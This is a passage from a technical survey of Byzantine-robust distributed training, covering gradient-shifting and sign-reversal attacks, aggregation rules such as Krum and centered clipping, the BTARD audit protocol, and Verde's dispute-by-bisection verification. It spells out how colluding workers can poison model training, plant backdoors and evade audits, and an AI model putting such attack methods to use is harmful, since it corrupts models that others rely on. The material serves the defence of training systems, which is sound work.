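Plain averaging did best, even though a single worker can control its result. If a fifth of the workers shift their reports by σ, the average shifts by only 0.2σ, whereas Krum passes on the whole shift when it selects one of their reports. The trimmed mean in this test kept the values nearest the median, so it could discard honest values on the far side while keeping the shifted ones. Bulyan's shortlist can increase the attackers' share of the reports. In a similar test on MNIST, it kept 27 of the 51 reports, and the 12 dishonest ones could have made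 up nearly half the shortlist.

The number of attackers was within the limits the defences were designed to tolerate. With 51 workers, Bulyan's guarantee covers up to 12 dishonest ones and Krum's covers up to 24. Krum lost a third of its accuracy even when only 5 per cent of the workers were dishonest. This result is consistent with the 2017 theorem, which requires the true gradient to be much longer than the sampling error, but it suggests that ordinary training doesn't meet that requirement.

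The attackers also didn't need to see other workers' reports. All workers drew from the same data, so the dishonest ones could estimate the mean and spread from their own batches. Keeping reports secret until everyone had submitted would therefore not have stopped them. Baruch and colleagues also used similar shifts to plant backdoors.

### Close to the gradient but pointing the wrong way

*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) identified a weakness in the guarantees for robust aggregation rules. Proofs usually bound the distance between a rule's result and the true gradient, but to reduce the loss, the result must point in roughly the right direction, with a positive dot product with the true gradient.

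Suppose an aggregation rule guarantees an error of at most 2. If the true gradient is 10, the result lies between 8 and 12, and any update in that range reduces the loss if the step is small enough. Later in training, the gradient may be only 1. The result then lies between −1 and 3, so the coordinator can move the model the wrong way even though the guarantee holds. As in the descent inequality, progress is certain only while the gradient is larger than the error bound.

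In an example for the median from Xie and colleagues, three honest workers report −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two dishonest workers report −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, only 0.2 from the honest average but with the opposite sign. In their example for Krum, six honest workers report 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, which average about 0.22, and three dishonest workers all report −0.1. Krum selects −0.1 because the three dishonest reports are identical and two honest reports are close to them.

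They also prove that the median can fail this way whenever honest workers outnumber dishonest ones by one and the gradient is small compared with the noise. With 13 honest and 12 dishonest workers, the attackers can reverse the median's expected direction when every entry of the gradient is below about 0.29σ.

The experiments trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. The attackers took the average of the honest workers' gradients, reversed its sign, and scaled it up or down. With 12 dishonest workers, the median failed at both scales tested, a tenth and ten times the length of the honest average, and training stopped improving even when the attackers sent only zeros. With 11 dishonest workers, Krum rejected reversed gradients ten times as long as the honest average but failed when they were the same length or shorter. This explains why Krum succeeded in its original tests,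 where the attackers greatly scaled up their reversed gradient.

In these tests, 44 to 48 per cent of the workers were dishonest, which is close to the limit of what any rule can withstand. Baruch and colleagues' results are more worrying in practice because a fifth of the workers or fewer caused the damage.

### Why the coordinator needs a record of past reports

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* proves that no method can reliably reach the optimum if it ignores which worker sent which report. This covers Krum, the medians, the trimmed mean and every other rule that uses only the current round, so a better rule of this kind would not solve the problem.

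The proof constructs two training problems that look identical to such a method. In one, all workers are honest and the loss is w²/2 − 0.1w, which is minimized at w = 0.1. A worker's batch usually gives a gradient of w, but one time in a hundred it gives w − 10. The average is w − 0.1, the true gradient.

In the other problem, the loss is w²/2, with its minimum at 0, and every honest worker reports w. Six per cent of the workers are dishonest, and they take turns sending w − 10, so about one report in a hundred has this value. The coordinator receives the same mixture of numbers in both problems, so a method that ignores who sent each report gives the same answer in both. That answer must be at least 0.05 from the minimum in one of them.

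More rounds of training don't remove this error. In general, the remaining excess loss is at least of order δσ²/μ, where μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The attackers can push the model further when the loss is flatter.

A coordinator that knows which worker sent each value can tell the two problems apart by averaging each worker's values over many rounds. When everyone is honest, the unusual value comes from different workers each time, so every worker averages about w − 0.1. When some are dishonest, the honest workers average w, while the dishonest ones, who each send w − 10 about one round in six, average about w − 1.7.

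### How worker momentum exposes a constant shift

*Worker momentum* is a simple way to do this averaging. Each worker keeps a running average m of its gradients and sends that instead of its latest gradient g:

m ← (1 − β)g + βm

With β = 0.9, the newest gradient has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, the one before that 0.081, and so on. Independent noise partly cancels. Averaging multiplies its variance by the sum of the squared weights, 0.01/(1 − 0.81), or about 0.053, so the standard deviation falls to about 23 per cent of σ. With β = 0.99, it falls to about 7 per cent.

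Momentum doesn't cancel a constant shift, because its weights add up to 1. A shift of σ is as large as the honest noise without momentum, but more than four times as large with it. In the model with a million parameters, honest reports lie about 230σ from their mean and the shifted one lies 1,000σ away, so the coordinator can reject it with an ordinary robust rule. Dishonest workers don't have to use momentum, but to stay hidden they must reduce their shift to about 0.23σ, which does correspondingly less damage.

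Momentum also means that the coordinator has to take smaller steps. The running average includes gradients computed at earlier parameter values, and a higher β gives older gradients more weight. Smaller steps keep these gradients approximately correct for the current parameters.

### Centered clipping

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi found that older aggregation rules can introduce a persistent error even when nobody attacks, so they proposed a new one. Medians and Krum return a typical report, but the correct update is the average, and the two differ when the noise is lopsided. In one of their examples the average is 1.5 and the median is about 1.26, and adding more workers doesn't remove the difference.

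They demonstrated this on a version of MNIST in which half of the images showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and so on. Sixteen honest workers each computed gradients on one image at a time. With either the coordinate-wise or the geometric median, the model reached only 75 per cent accuracy because it learned the two most common digits and ignored the rest. They warn that language data often produce lopsided noise too.

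Their rule, *centered clipping*, starts from an estimate v of the right answer, normally the previous round's result. The coordinator measures how far each report xᵢ is from v, shortens any difference longer than a radius τ, and adds the average of the differences to v:

v ← v + (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

If the previous result was 1.0 and τ is 0.5, the earlier reports of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and −19 differ from that result by −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and −20. The coordinator shortens the last difference to −0.5. The differences then average −0.04, so the new result is 0.96, fairly close to the honest workers' average of 1.075. One worker can move the result by at most τ/n, or 0.1 here, however extreme its report.

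If the starting estimate is poor, the coordinator can repeat the step. Starting from 0, repeated steps on the same reports give 0.3, 0.6 and 0.84, and the estimate eventually settles at 0.95. The experiments usually needed only one step per round. The computation grows in proportion to the number of workers, whereas Krum compares every pair of reports. Because the rule averages most reports unchanged, it avoids the bias of the median.

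The proven guarantee for centered clipping is much weaker than these examples suggest. It covers at most 10 per cent dishonest workers, and at that level it allows an error up to 20 times the typical distance between two honest reports. The researchers say they didn't try to make the constants small. The coordinator also has to choose the clipping radius τ to suit the spread of the honest reports, which it doesn't know, but in tests without momentum, accuracy remained good for radii from 0.1 to 1,000.

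### What the combination guarantees

With worker momentum and a suitable robust rule, training can approach a point where the gradient is zero. After T rounds, leaving out constants and smaller terms, *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* proves that

average of ‖g‖² ≲ √((σ²/T)(1/n + δ))

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as T grows, so no fixed error remains. The coordinator achieves this by using smaller steps and more momentum for longer runs, which reduces the noise that can hide an attack.

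Dishonest workers still slow training down. If ten of 100 workers are dishonest, the formula implies that training takes about 11 times as many rounds as it would with none. Adding workers hardly helps if the dishonest share stays the same, because a thousand workers would need only about 8 per cent fewer rounds than a hundred.

The researchers tested the defence by training ResNet-20, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. Five workers were dishonest in most tests, and 11 were in the test of Xie and colleagues' attack. Momentum generally improved every aggregation rule. Centered clipping did best in almost every case, and under Baruch and colleagues' attack it nearly matched the accuracy of training without attackers.

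The guarantee depends on the dishonest workers staying the same throughout. If a different set of workers can be dishonest in each round, past reports don't help identify the dishonest workers in the next round, and the impossibility result applies to every method. Xie and colleagues' original experiments fit this case, because the attackers replaced a new random selection of reports each round. In a permissionless system, an attacker could do much the same by abandoning accounts and opening new ones. The paper suggests registering participants in advance, which a permissionless system by definition does not do.

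### When honest workers hold different data

Momentum averages each worker's gradients over time, which separates workers with a lasting difference from workers whose differences cancel out. If honest workers hold different data, their differences last too. For example, a hospital that treats mostly children will send unusual gradients in every round, so momentum makes it stand out more clearly. The coordinator cannot tell whether the hospital is an attacker or the only source of information about children.

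Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, prove that this ambiguity limits every algorithm. Let ζ² be the average squared distance between an honest worker's true gradient and the mean of all honest workers' true gradients. In the worst case, the squared gradient norm at the end of training is at least of order δζ², however long training lasts.

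They also designed an attack in which every dishonest worker copies the same honest worker. The copies are genuine gradients, so no test of a single report could reject them, but they give one worker's data too much influence. A free-rider who copies others to save effort could cause the same harm without intending to. With five dishonest workers out of 25, the accuracy on MNIST was as follows:

| Rule | Same data | Different data | Different data, with bucketing |
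|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.2% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centered clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

In *bucketing*, the coordinator puts the reports into small random groups, here pairs, and applies the robust rule to the groups' averages. Each average mixes different data, so the averages differ less than the individual reports do. But one dishonest report can corrupt a whole group's average. If five dishonest workers out of 25 land in different groups, they control five of the 13 groups, which raises their share from 20 to 38 per cent. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that an unlucky grouping may not reduce the differences at all, so bucketing gives no worst-case guarantee.

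Recent work has defined the limit more exactly. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, assume that the average squared difference between honest workers' true gradients and their mean is at most G² + B²‖g‖². The G² part remains when training reaches a minimum, while the other part disappears with the gradient. For a rule whose worst-case error ratio is κ, they prove that robust training without momentum leaves two errors, of order

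κσ²/(1 − κB²) and κG²/(1 − κB²)

Worker momentum eliminates the σ² error but not the G² error. Ruan and colleagues prove matching lower bounds for both. Their proof uses an aggregation rule built to make the largest error that κ allows, so a particular rule such as the median may do better. The remaining error disappears if G is zero, which can happen when a model has enough parameters to fit every honest worker's data at once. Karimireddy and colleagues had also pointed out this exception.

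Ruan and colleagues tested the two errors separately on MNIST with 17 honest workers. When the workers had similar data but used only one image per batch, momentum brought robust training close to plain averaging. When they had very different data and used batches of 64, momentum made almost no difference, and a gap between robust training and plain averaging remained. When four of the workers were dishonest, batches were small and data differed between workers, momentum helped under all three attacks tested but again didn't close the gap.

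In *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026) extended the method to Muon, a newer optimizer that rescales each matrix of updates so that no direction dominates. They trained an 11-million-parameter image network on CIFAR-10 with β = 0.9 and the geometric median. With eight of 25 workers dishonest, accuracy was 90.1 per cent when the honest workers had similar data and 69.1 per cent when their data differed strongly. A stronger attack, in which five dishonest workers tested possible reports against the coordinator's rule before choosing one, reduced accuracy from 88.1 to 36.5 per cent. With plain averaging, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, no better than guessing. They also trained a language model under attack, but it had 38 million parameters, about 1,900 times fewer than Covenant-72B.

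When workers hold different data, accuracy can fall even without an attack, so attackers do not cause all of the loss in such tests. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026) tests a defence against dishonest majorities and also reports its accuracy without attackers. As the workers' data diverged, accuracy fell from 91.0 to 84.2 per cent with no attackers, and from 82.7 to 66.9 per cent when 70 per cent of the workers sent reversed gradients.

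Decentralized training on public text can avoid most of this problem. If the coordinator assigns every worker random batches from the same collection, the honest workers' true gradients are equal and ζ is zero. Their reports then differ only by sampling noise, which momentum reduces. Karimireddy and colleagues note that a server holding all the training data can overcome the limit, and they name volunteer computing as a typical case. The batches have to be random, because if each worker keeps its own part of the collection for the whole run, and one part is mostly legal documents while another is mostly recipes, the honest workers' true gradients will again differ in every round.

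## BTARD and training without a trusted server

Krum and centered clipping both rely on a coordinator to receive every report and apply the rule honestly. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) describes a protocol that needs no coordinator and gives no worker special authority. In this protocol, called BTARD (Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce), workers average their gradients among themselves, audit one another at random and ban those who cheat. BTARD requires public training data and an honest majority. The dishonest minority may collude and know everything except the honest workers' private keys and the secrets behind the random draws.

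### How a worker can falsify the average

BTARD builds on butterfly all-reduce. With 16 workers, each one cuts its gradient into 16 slices and sends one slice to each worker. Worker 3, for example, receives everybody's third slice, averages them and sends the result to the others. Each worker sends about as much data as in ring all-reduce.

This lets a dishonest worker return a false average for the slice it handles, as well as send a false gradient. A median or a clipping rule cannot prevent the false average, because the dishonest worker is the one who is supposed to apply the rule. With 16 workers, one dishonest worker controls a sixteenth of the parameters, and seven colluding workers control 44 per cent.

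If every worker sent its whole gradient to every other worker, each could compute the average itself. Some earlier protocols work this way, but their traffic grows with the number of workers, which all-reduce is designed to avoid.

### One round, up to the average

In BTARD, a public random number from the previous round and a worker's own identifier together determine which examples the worker must process, so it cannot choose its batch. Anyone can therefore work out what gradient the worker should report. Copying another worker's gradient is useless because that worker had a different batch.

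After computing its gradient, each worker broadcasts a hash of every slice. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the slice does, and it reveals nothing useful about the contents. The workers exchange the slices only after broadcasting the hashes, and each recipient checks the slices it receives against their hashes. A worker therefore cannot read the others' slices before committing to its own, or later deny what it sent. Digital signatures prevent anyone from forging these messages.

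Each worker then combines the slices it has received by centered clipping, broadcasts a hash of the result, and sends the result to everyone.

The workers next draw a new random number together. Each picks a secret string and broadcasts its hash, and they reveal the strings once everyone has broadcast a hash. Combining the strings bit by bit gives a number that nobody could predict as long as at least one string was random. If a worker refuses to reveal its string because it dislikes the outcome, the others ban it and draw again.

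### Checking an average without collecting the gradients

The result of centered clipping is easy to check because, when the repeated steps settle, the clipped differences between the reports and the result add up to zero. In the earlier example, the reports were 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and −19, the clipping radius was 0.5, and the result settled at 0.95. After clipping, the differences from 0.95 are −0.05, 0.05, 0.15, 0.35 and −0.5, which add up to zero. If the worker in charge of the slice had returned 0.5 instead, the clipped differences would have been 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, which add up to 1.4.

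For a real slice, each difference is a long vector, and collecting these vectors would require as much communication as collecting the gradients. The workers therefore use the new random number to generate a random direction z. Each worker takes the dot product of z with its own clipped difference and broadcasts the result, which is a single number. These numbers add up to zero if the differences do. Otherwise, they add up to zero only if z is exactly perpendicular to the sum of the differences, which has probability zero in exact arithmetic. Each worker must commit to its average before learning z, because otherwise it could add an error perpendicular to z, which the check would miss.

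Colluders can still cheat by broadcasting false numbers that bring the total back to zero. An honest averager would notice, because it holds all the slices and can compute the right numbers, but a dishonest one won't report the cheating. In that case, only a later audit of a worker that broadcast false numbers exposes it, and the others then ban both that worker and the averager that covered for it.

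Another check limits the damage in the meantime. Each worker announces whether the returned average is farther than a set distance from its own slice. If more than half report that it is, all the workers repeat the averaging for that slice. This takes a lot of work but rarely happens when everyone is honest.

These checks add a few numbers and hashes for each combination of worker and slice, so the extra traffic grows with the square of the number of workers and does not depend on the size of the model. Sixty-four workers exchange 4,096 numbers of each kind per round, while 10,000 workers would exchange 100 million.

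### Audits and bans

The random number also selects m validators and m workers for them to check. Each validator recomputes its target's last gradient instead of computing a new one. If the result doesn't match the hashes, the validator accuses the target. Every worker then repeats the computation, and they ban the target if it cheated or the validator if the accusation was false. Dishonest workers can't slow training down for long with false accusations, because each one gets one of them banned.

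Some offences are visible only to the victim, such as when a worker doesn't send another worker its slice. The victim can then remove the offender without proof, but only by leaving too. If a dishonest worker uses this rule against an honest one, the dishonest share falls slightly, for example from seven in 16 (43.8 per cent) to six in 14 (42.9 per cent). If all seven dishonest workers did this, only two workers would remain, both honest. The rule therefore preserves the honest majority, but a dishonest minority can use it to remove most of the computing power.

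### How long a cheat lasts

If m of n workers undergo a check in each step and all validators are honest, a worker that cheats constantly escapes t steps with probability

(1 − m/n)ᵗ

With 16 workers and one validator, a cheating worker lasts 16 steps on average before being caught. It has a 36 per cent chance of lasting 16 steps and a 4 per cent chance of lasting 50.

Dishonest validators approve their accomplices' work without checking it, which lowers the chance of detection to about m(1 − δ)/n per step. When seven of the 16 workers are dishonest, each lasts about 28 steps on average before being caught. The last of the seven would survive about 74 steps if the chance of detection stayed the same, but it rises as bans increase the honest share of workers.

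An attacker gains nothing by cheating less often. A worker that cheats in every tenth step stays ten times as long before it is banned, but the expected number of bad gradients is the same. Limiting this total is the main advantage of bans over robust aggregation alone, which limits each error but lets errors continue throughout training.

Validation uses a fraction m/n of the workers' computation, because validators don't contribute gradients of their own. A large network needs many validators. With 1,000 workers and one validator per step, a cheater would go undetected for about 1,000 steps.

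BTARD needs much less computation than schemes that duplicate the work, because it accepts some bad gradients until its audits catch the dishonest workers. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) describes DRACO, which recovers the exact gradient in every step if at least 2q + 1 workers perform each task when q workers are dishonest. With seven dishonest workers, that means 15 copies of every task, so 16 workers would produce barely more than one worker alone. DRACO also needs a trusted server.

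### Tests on images and text

Gorbunov and colleagues first trained ResNet-18, an image network, on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers. Without attackers, their standard setup reached 93.5 per cent accuracy. BTARD's final accuracy was 0.6 per cent lower with strong clipping, which shortened almost half of the vectors, and 0.1 per cent higher with weak clipping, which shortened almost none.

In the next experiments, seven workers were attackers. They behaved honestly for 1,000 steps, then attacked in every step until the others banned them. In some tests they reversed their gradients or all sent vectors in the same random direction, scaled up a thousandfold in both cases. In others they trained on wrong labels, sent gradients 1,000 steps old, or used the subtler attacks of Baruch and colleagues or of Xie and colleagues.

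With strong clipping and one validator, BTARD recovered from every attack except that of Baruch and colleagues. Recovering from that one required a second validator, which brought the share of computation used for auditing to an eighth. The workers usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps, and accuracy soon returned to its earlier level. Plain averaging, the two medians and centered clipping on a trusted server failed against most of the attacks. The coordinate-wise median did not converge even when every worker was honest.

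Neither clipping strength was best in every case. Weak clipping let more of the very large vectors through, while strong clipping was more vulnerable to small, coordinated shifts because it makes the result behave more like a median. Attacking later, at step 10,000, made no significant difference. When only three workers were dishonest, or when the attackers cheated at every tenth step, one validator was enough at either strength.

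The second model was ALBERT-large, a language model that has about 17 million parameters because all its layers share the same weights. Sixteen rented machines trained it on text from Wikipedia, with seven of them dishonest and one validator per step. Without attacks, BTARD's final loss was at most 1.3 per cent higher than with ordinary all-reduce. Some attacks raised the loss sharply, but the model recovered much faster than if training had restarted from scratch.

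In the largest test, 31 of 64 machines were dishonest and four validators worked in each step. The damage from reversed gradients peaked about 20 steps into the attack. The honest workers banned all 31 attackers within 100 to 150 steps, close to the simple audit formula's prediction of about 125 steps for the last ban. The loss was back on its original curve after about 150 steps. The researchers ran each of the two attacks only once at this scale.

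The language-model tests also left out the attacks of Baruch and colleagues and of Xie and colleagues. Gorbunov and colleagues explain that the attackers would have needed an extra round of all-reduce in every step to coordinate. This reason is weak for the Baruch attack, since Baruch and colleagues had shown that dishonest workers can estimate the spread of honest gradients from their own batches. The one attack that had required a second validator in the image tests therefore remains untested on text.

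The checks took little time. Centered clipping needed several iterations per step, and stopping it early lowered the final accuracy on images. But even on a CPU, it lengthened each training step by less than 4 per cent during an attack.

### What the proofs cover

Let ε be the gradient length at which training may stop, L the rate at which the gradient can change, D the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, and σ² the variance of the sampling noise. Leaving out constants, BTARD needs at most about

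LD/ε² + LDσ²/(nε⁴) + nδσ²/(mε²)

steps. Training without attackers needs the first two terms anyway, and the third is the delay that dishonest workers cause. Halving ε multiplies the second term by 16 but the third only by four. For a sufficiently demanding target, attackers therefore add almost nothing to the total. In the corresponding bound for worker momentum with centered clipping on a trusted server, their term is δσ²/ε⁴, which grows as fast as the ordinary noise term and never becomes negligible. BTARD does better because each dishonest worker can cheat only a limited number of times before a ban.

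This result assumes that all workers draw from the same data, that extreme gradients are rare, and that every honest worker knows exactly how many others are cheating in each step. Gorbunov and colleagues concede that the last assumption is unrealistic. They prove a second version without it, in which the attackers' term is n times larger. In that version, the workers take a plain average instead of clipping, and rely on the other checks and the bans.

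Both versions also require that no more than about 10 per cent of the workers be dishonest. That allows one dishonest worker in the 16-worker tests and six in the 64-worker test, but those tests had seven and 31. Training language models can also produce extreme gradients too often for the main theorems to apply. The researchers designed a variant for this case and used it for ALBERT-large, but their proof for the variant covers only convex problems, in which every local minimum is also a global one, and training neural networks is not a convex problem. The claim that BTARD can withstand an attack by almost half of the workers therefore rests only on experiments.

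### Letting strangers join

The basic protocol starts with a list of workers and can remove them but not add new ones. Most open projects want newcomers, but admitting them could let a banned attacker return under a new name or register many names at once. BTARD's entry rule requires as much computation for each name as an honest worker performs.

A newcomer computes gradients and publishes their hashes like everyone else, but the others leave its gradients out of the average. It may not combine slices or act as a validator. It becomes a full member after T successful audits by randomly chosen workers. Even then, a single missing or wrong hash gets it banned. There can be at most half as many newcomers as full members, and any others who want to join wait in a queue.

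Suppose an attacker with one machine tries to support two names, computing honestly for the first with probability p in each step and for the second otherwise. The expected number of names that pass is

pᵀ + (1 − p)ᵀ

This is about 0.002 if T is 10 and the attacker divides its time equally, compared with 1 if it puts all its time into one name. Splitting the machine therefore hurts the attacker, and its share of the membership roughly matches its share of the computing power. The membership share can be slightly larger because dishonest validators can approve accomplices without checking them and use the saved computation for extra names.

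The rule makes security depend on who controls most of the hardware, rather than most of the accounts. Hardware is harder to fake, but a wealthy attacker can rent it. The rule also cannot exclude anyone permanently. With T = 10 and the odds from the 16-worker example, an attacker would work honestly for about 284 steps to gain admission, cheat for about 28 before its next ban, and start again, so it would be cheating about 9 per cent of the time. A higher T lowers this share but makes honest newcomers do more work that nobody uses. Gorbunov and colleagues suggest setting T by experiment, so that the model recovers fully and makes some progress before banned attackers can return. In their tests, a probation of a tenth of the training time was more than three times as long as the slowest recovery. They call the entry rule a heuristic, and their convergence proofs do not cover it. They ran no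 experiments in which new workers could join.

### Where the protocol is exposed

BTARD requires every worker to have the same data. This is a minor restriction for web text, but it means BTARD can't be used for most federated learning, where the data are private.

The audits also compare hashes, which match only if two machines produce exactly the same numbers. The ALBERT-large tests used only one model of graphics processor. With mixed hardware, rounding differences could lead an honest validator to accuse an honest worker, and the workers asked to settle the dispute might disagree for the same reason.

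The protocol also does not undo the damage done before a ban. Training continues from the corrupted parameters, and the model recovers only if enough honest steps follow. With 16 workers and one validator, an attacker who waits until the final step has a 15 in 16 chance of escaping a check, and no steps remain to repair the model. Clipping limits what the attacker can do in one step, and the organisers could add some steps with trusted workers or go back to an earlier copy. But they would first have to notice the problem, and the tests measured only loss and accuracy, which may not reveal a backdoor.

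### What later open runs adopted

Borzunov, Diskin and Ryabinin, three of BTARD's four designers, also helped organise two public training runs, both of which relied on knowing who the participants were. *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov et al., 2021) describes the first, in which 40 volunteers contributed 91 devices to train sahajBERT, a Bengali language model of the ALBERT-large type, which converged in eight days. Each volunteer submitted a username from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and moderators added it to a list. A central server then issued temporary passes, and the workers ignored messages from anyone without one. This kept strangers out, but the passes could not be used to check whether an approved volunteer was sending correct gradients.

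The second run trained an image generator that required as much computation as a 1.1-billion-parameter model. It lasted two and a half months, and 37 volunteers besides the organisers each contributed for at least ten minutes. They too had to join through a Hugging Face organisation. In *Training Transformers Together*, Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2022) recommend authentication, robust aggregation or both, and cite BTARD as an example of robust aggregation.

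Covenant-72B did admit strangers, and it avoided false averages more simply. Lidin and colleagues explain that its workers compressed their pseudo-gradients more than 146-fold and uploaded them to shared storage. With their compression settings, a report on all 72 billion parameters takes about 2 gigabytes. That is small enough for every worker to download all the selected reports and average them itself, so nobody has to trust anyone else's averaging. But the workers did depend on a validator, which selected reports mainly by their effect on the loss. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) had introduced this method with a 1.2-billion-parameter model.

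Pipeline parallelism needs different checks because workers pass activations from one group of layers to the next, and *SENTINEL* (2026) points out that defences for averaging gradients do not protect those activations. BTARD, like Krum, could therefore protect only the averaging among workers that hold the same layers.

IOTA, a pipeline system on the Bittensor network, is closest to BTARD in its methods. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes validators that repeat part of a randomly chosen worker's training without the worker knowing when. Each pair of workers averages a different slice, so a false average shows up as a disagreement between the two. In an illustration with 50 workers, ten of them deceptive, the pattern of disagreements exposed all ten. But 45 of the 1,225 slices would belong to two deceptive workers, who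 could return the same false average. Quinque and colleagues argue that colluders can't exploit this because each worker knows only its own assignments, but colluders could compare theirs.

IOTA also brings back a central authority, an orchestrator that assigns the work and monitors every exchange. Its validators compare results by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, rather than requiring an exact match. Honest workers with different hardware can then pass the audit, but so can a dishonest worker whose error is small enough. Cosine similarity alone would also not detect a vector with the right direction but the wrong length.

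## Verde and checking gradients by repeating the work

BTARD settles a disputed gradient by having every worker recompute it, so each accusation interrupts the whole group. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol from the company Gensyn that needs much less work to settle a dispute. The protocol gives the same job to two or more workers, and a referee decides between them if their results differ. The referee only has to run one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, so it can be far too weak to train the model. The client gets the correct result if at least one of those workers is honest.

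The outsourced job may be a whole training run or, in decentralized training, the local steps behind one pseudo-gradient. According to Gensyn's announcement of *Verde*, keeping a list of approved suppliers would be simpler but would exclude the many people with small machines.

### How a dispute narrows to one operation

The client fixes everything that affects the result: the starting parameters, the data, the order of the batches, the optimizer and the random seeds. Each worker trains the model and sends a hash of its final checkpoint, which contains the parameters and whatever the optimizer has stored, such as running averages of past gradients. If the hashes match, the client accepts the result. If they differ, there must be a first training step at which the workers diverged, because they started from the same checkpoint.

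Bisection finds that step. Suppose the job has a million steps and the workers' checkpoints first differ after step 637,412. The referee asks both workers for a hash of their checkpoint at step 500,000. The hashes match, so the workers diverged later. The hashes at step 750,000 differ, so the workers had diverged by then. The hashes match at step 625,000 and differ at step 687,500. Each comparison halves the range, so 20 are enough for a million steps, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

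The same search works inside the disputed step, which is a fixed sequence of operations covering the forward pass through the network, the backward pass that produces the gradient, and the update. If there are 10,000 operations, the search needs 14 halvings to find the first one where the workers' results differ. The referee then runs only that operation, on inputs that both workers accept, to determine which of them computed it correctly.

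Verde follows this idea but makes fewer, larger comparisons. Hashing the full training state of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 15 seconds, too slow to do after every step. The workers instead save up to about 100 checkpoints during the job and send all the hashes at once. They then rerun only the interval in which the hashes first differ, saving checkpoints closer together, and repeat this until the interval is a single step. With 100 checkpoints each time, three rounds cover a million steps, and the reruns add about 1 per cent to the original computation. The checkpoints for this model take up a few terabytes. Saving 20 each time reduces this to a few hundred gigabytes but raises the added computation to between 5 and 6 per cent.

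For the disputed step, each worker sends a list with one hash per operation. At 32 bytes each, 10,000 hashes take up 320 kilobytes. The worker has already committed to this list, because Verde computes the checkpoint's hash from it. If the worker sends a different list during the dispute, the list won't match the checkpoint's hash.

The referee often doesn't need to compute anything. If the workers disagree about which operation comes next, it looks up the answer in the client's description of the model. If they disagree about an input, it traces that input back to the starting checkpoint or to an earlier operation on which they agreed. It runs the operation only if the workers agree on the inputs but disagree on the output. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

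Gensyn suggests that a smart contract could act as referee. But the Ethereum Virtual Machine, the most widely used platform for smart contracts, has no built-in arithmetic for fractional numbers, and Arun and colleagues leave a smart-contract referee to future work.

### What one honest worker guarantees

If all the workers given a job are dishonest but return different results, the referee exposes all but one of them and accepts a wrong answer. If they collude and return the same wrong result, no dispute begins.

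The client can reduce this risk by choosing more workers. If half of a large pool is dishonest and the client picks five workers at random, all five are dishonest about 3 per cent of the time. A majority vote among the same five would fail half the time, because three dishonest workers could outvote the other two. But the client pays for the same job five times, and in a permissionless system a Sybil attack can raise the dishonest share of the pool well above half.

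### Making different machines agree

Comparing hashes works only if honest workers get bit-for-bit identical results. Different types of graphics processor normally don't, because they add long sums in different orders, which changes the rounding. For example, 10⁸ + 1 − 10⁸ can give 0 or 1 depending on the order. Two honest workers could therefore dispute each other's results, and the referee would blame the one whose hardware was less like its own.

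Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of many terms. Gensyn's software library RepOps (Reproducible Operators) makes the processor add these terms in a fixed order, but lets it work on different entries at the same time, since they don't affect one another. The library also has its own versions of functions such as exponentials, which otherwise vary between machines.

A fixed order leaves some of the processor's parallel units idle. Arun and colleagues measured how much longer training took than with Nvidia's optimised routines:

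| Model | Nvidia T4, 16 GB | Nvidia A100, 40 GB |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | +258% | +312% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | +374% | +67% |

Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an A100 with more memory took 126 per cent longer. Larger matrices use more of the processor, which helps explain why Llama did better than DistilBERT on the A100. With two workers, the whole arrangement takes about 3.3 to 9.5 times as much computation as one unchecked run across these cases. Arun and colleagues put the computational overhead of cryptographic proofs at 10,000 times or more.

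RepOps supports only 32-bit arithmetic and a single graphics processor per worker. Developers commonly train in 16-bit formats to save memory and time. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight graphics processors, so Verde as published could not have checked that run.

### Accepting small differences instead

Verde is a form of optimistic verification, which accepts a result by default and investigates only if somebody challenges it. In *Game of Coding*, a tutorial that proposes a game-theoretic alternative, Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2026) argue that optimistic verification cannot handle approximate arithmetic, because tiny differences between honest results produce different hashes and look like cheating. They also object that it is slow to reach a final result, because challengers need time to respond, often several days.

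The objection about arithmetic is correct for ordinary software. RepOps removes the differences, but doing so has a drawback. The objection about delay is harder to answer. If a dispute shows that a gradient from three days ago was false, every later update started from corrupted parameters, so the coordinator must either wait for each challenge period to end or be prepared to return to an earlier checkpoint.

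*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead answers the arithmetic objection by allowing small differences. During a fine-tuning job, the worker saves a checkpoint every s steps and posts a hash of the whole series on a blockchain. A public random number selects the intervals to check only after the hash is posted, so the worker cannot prepare for the selection. Each member of a committee then repeats the selected intervals, starting from the worker's checkpoints.

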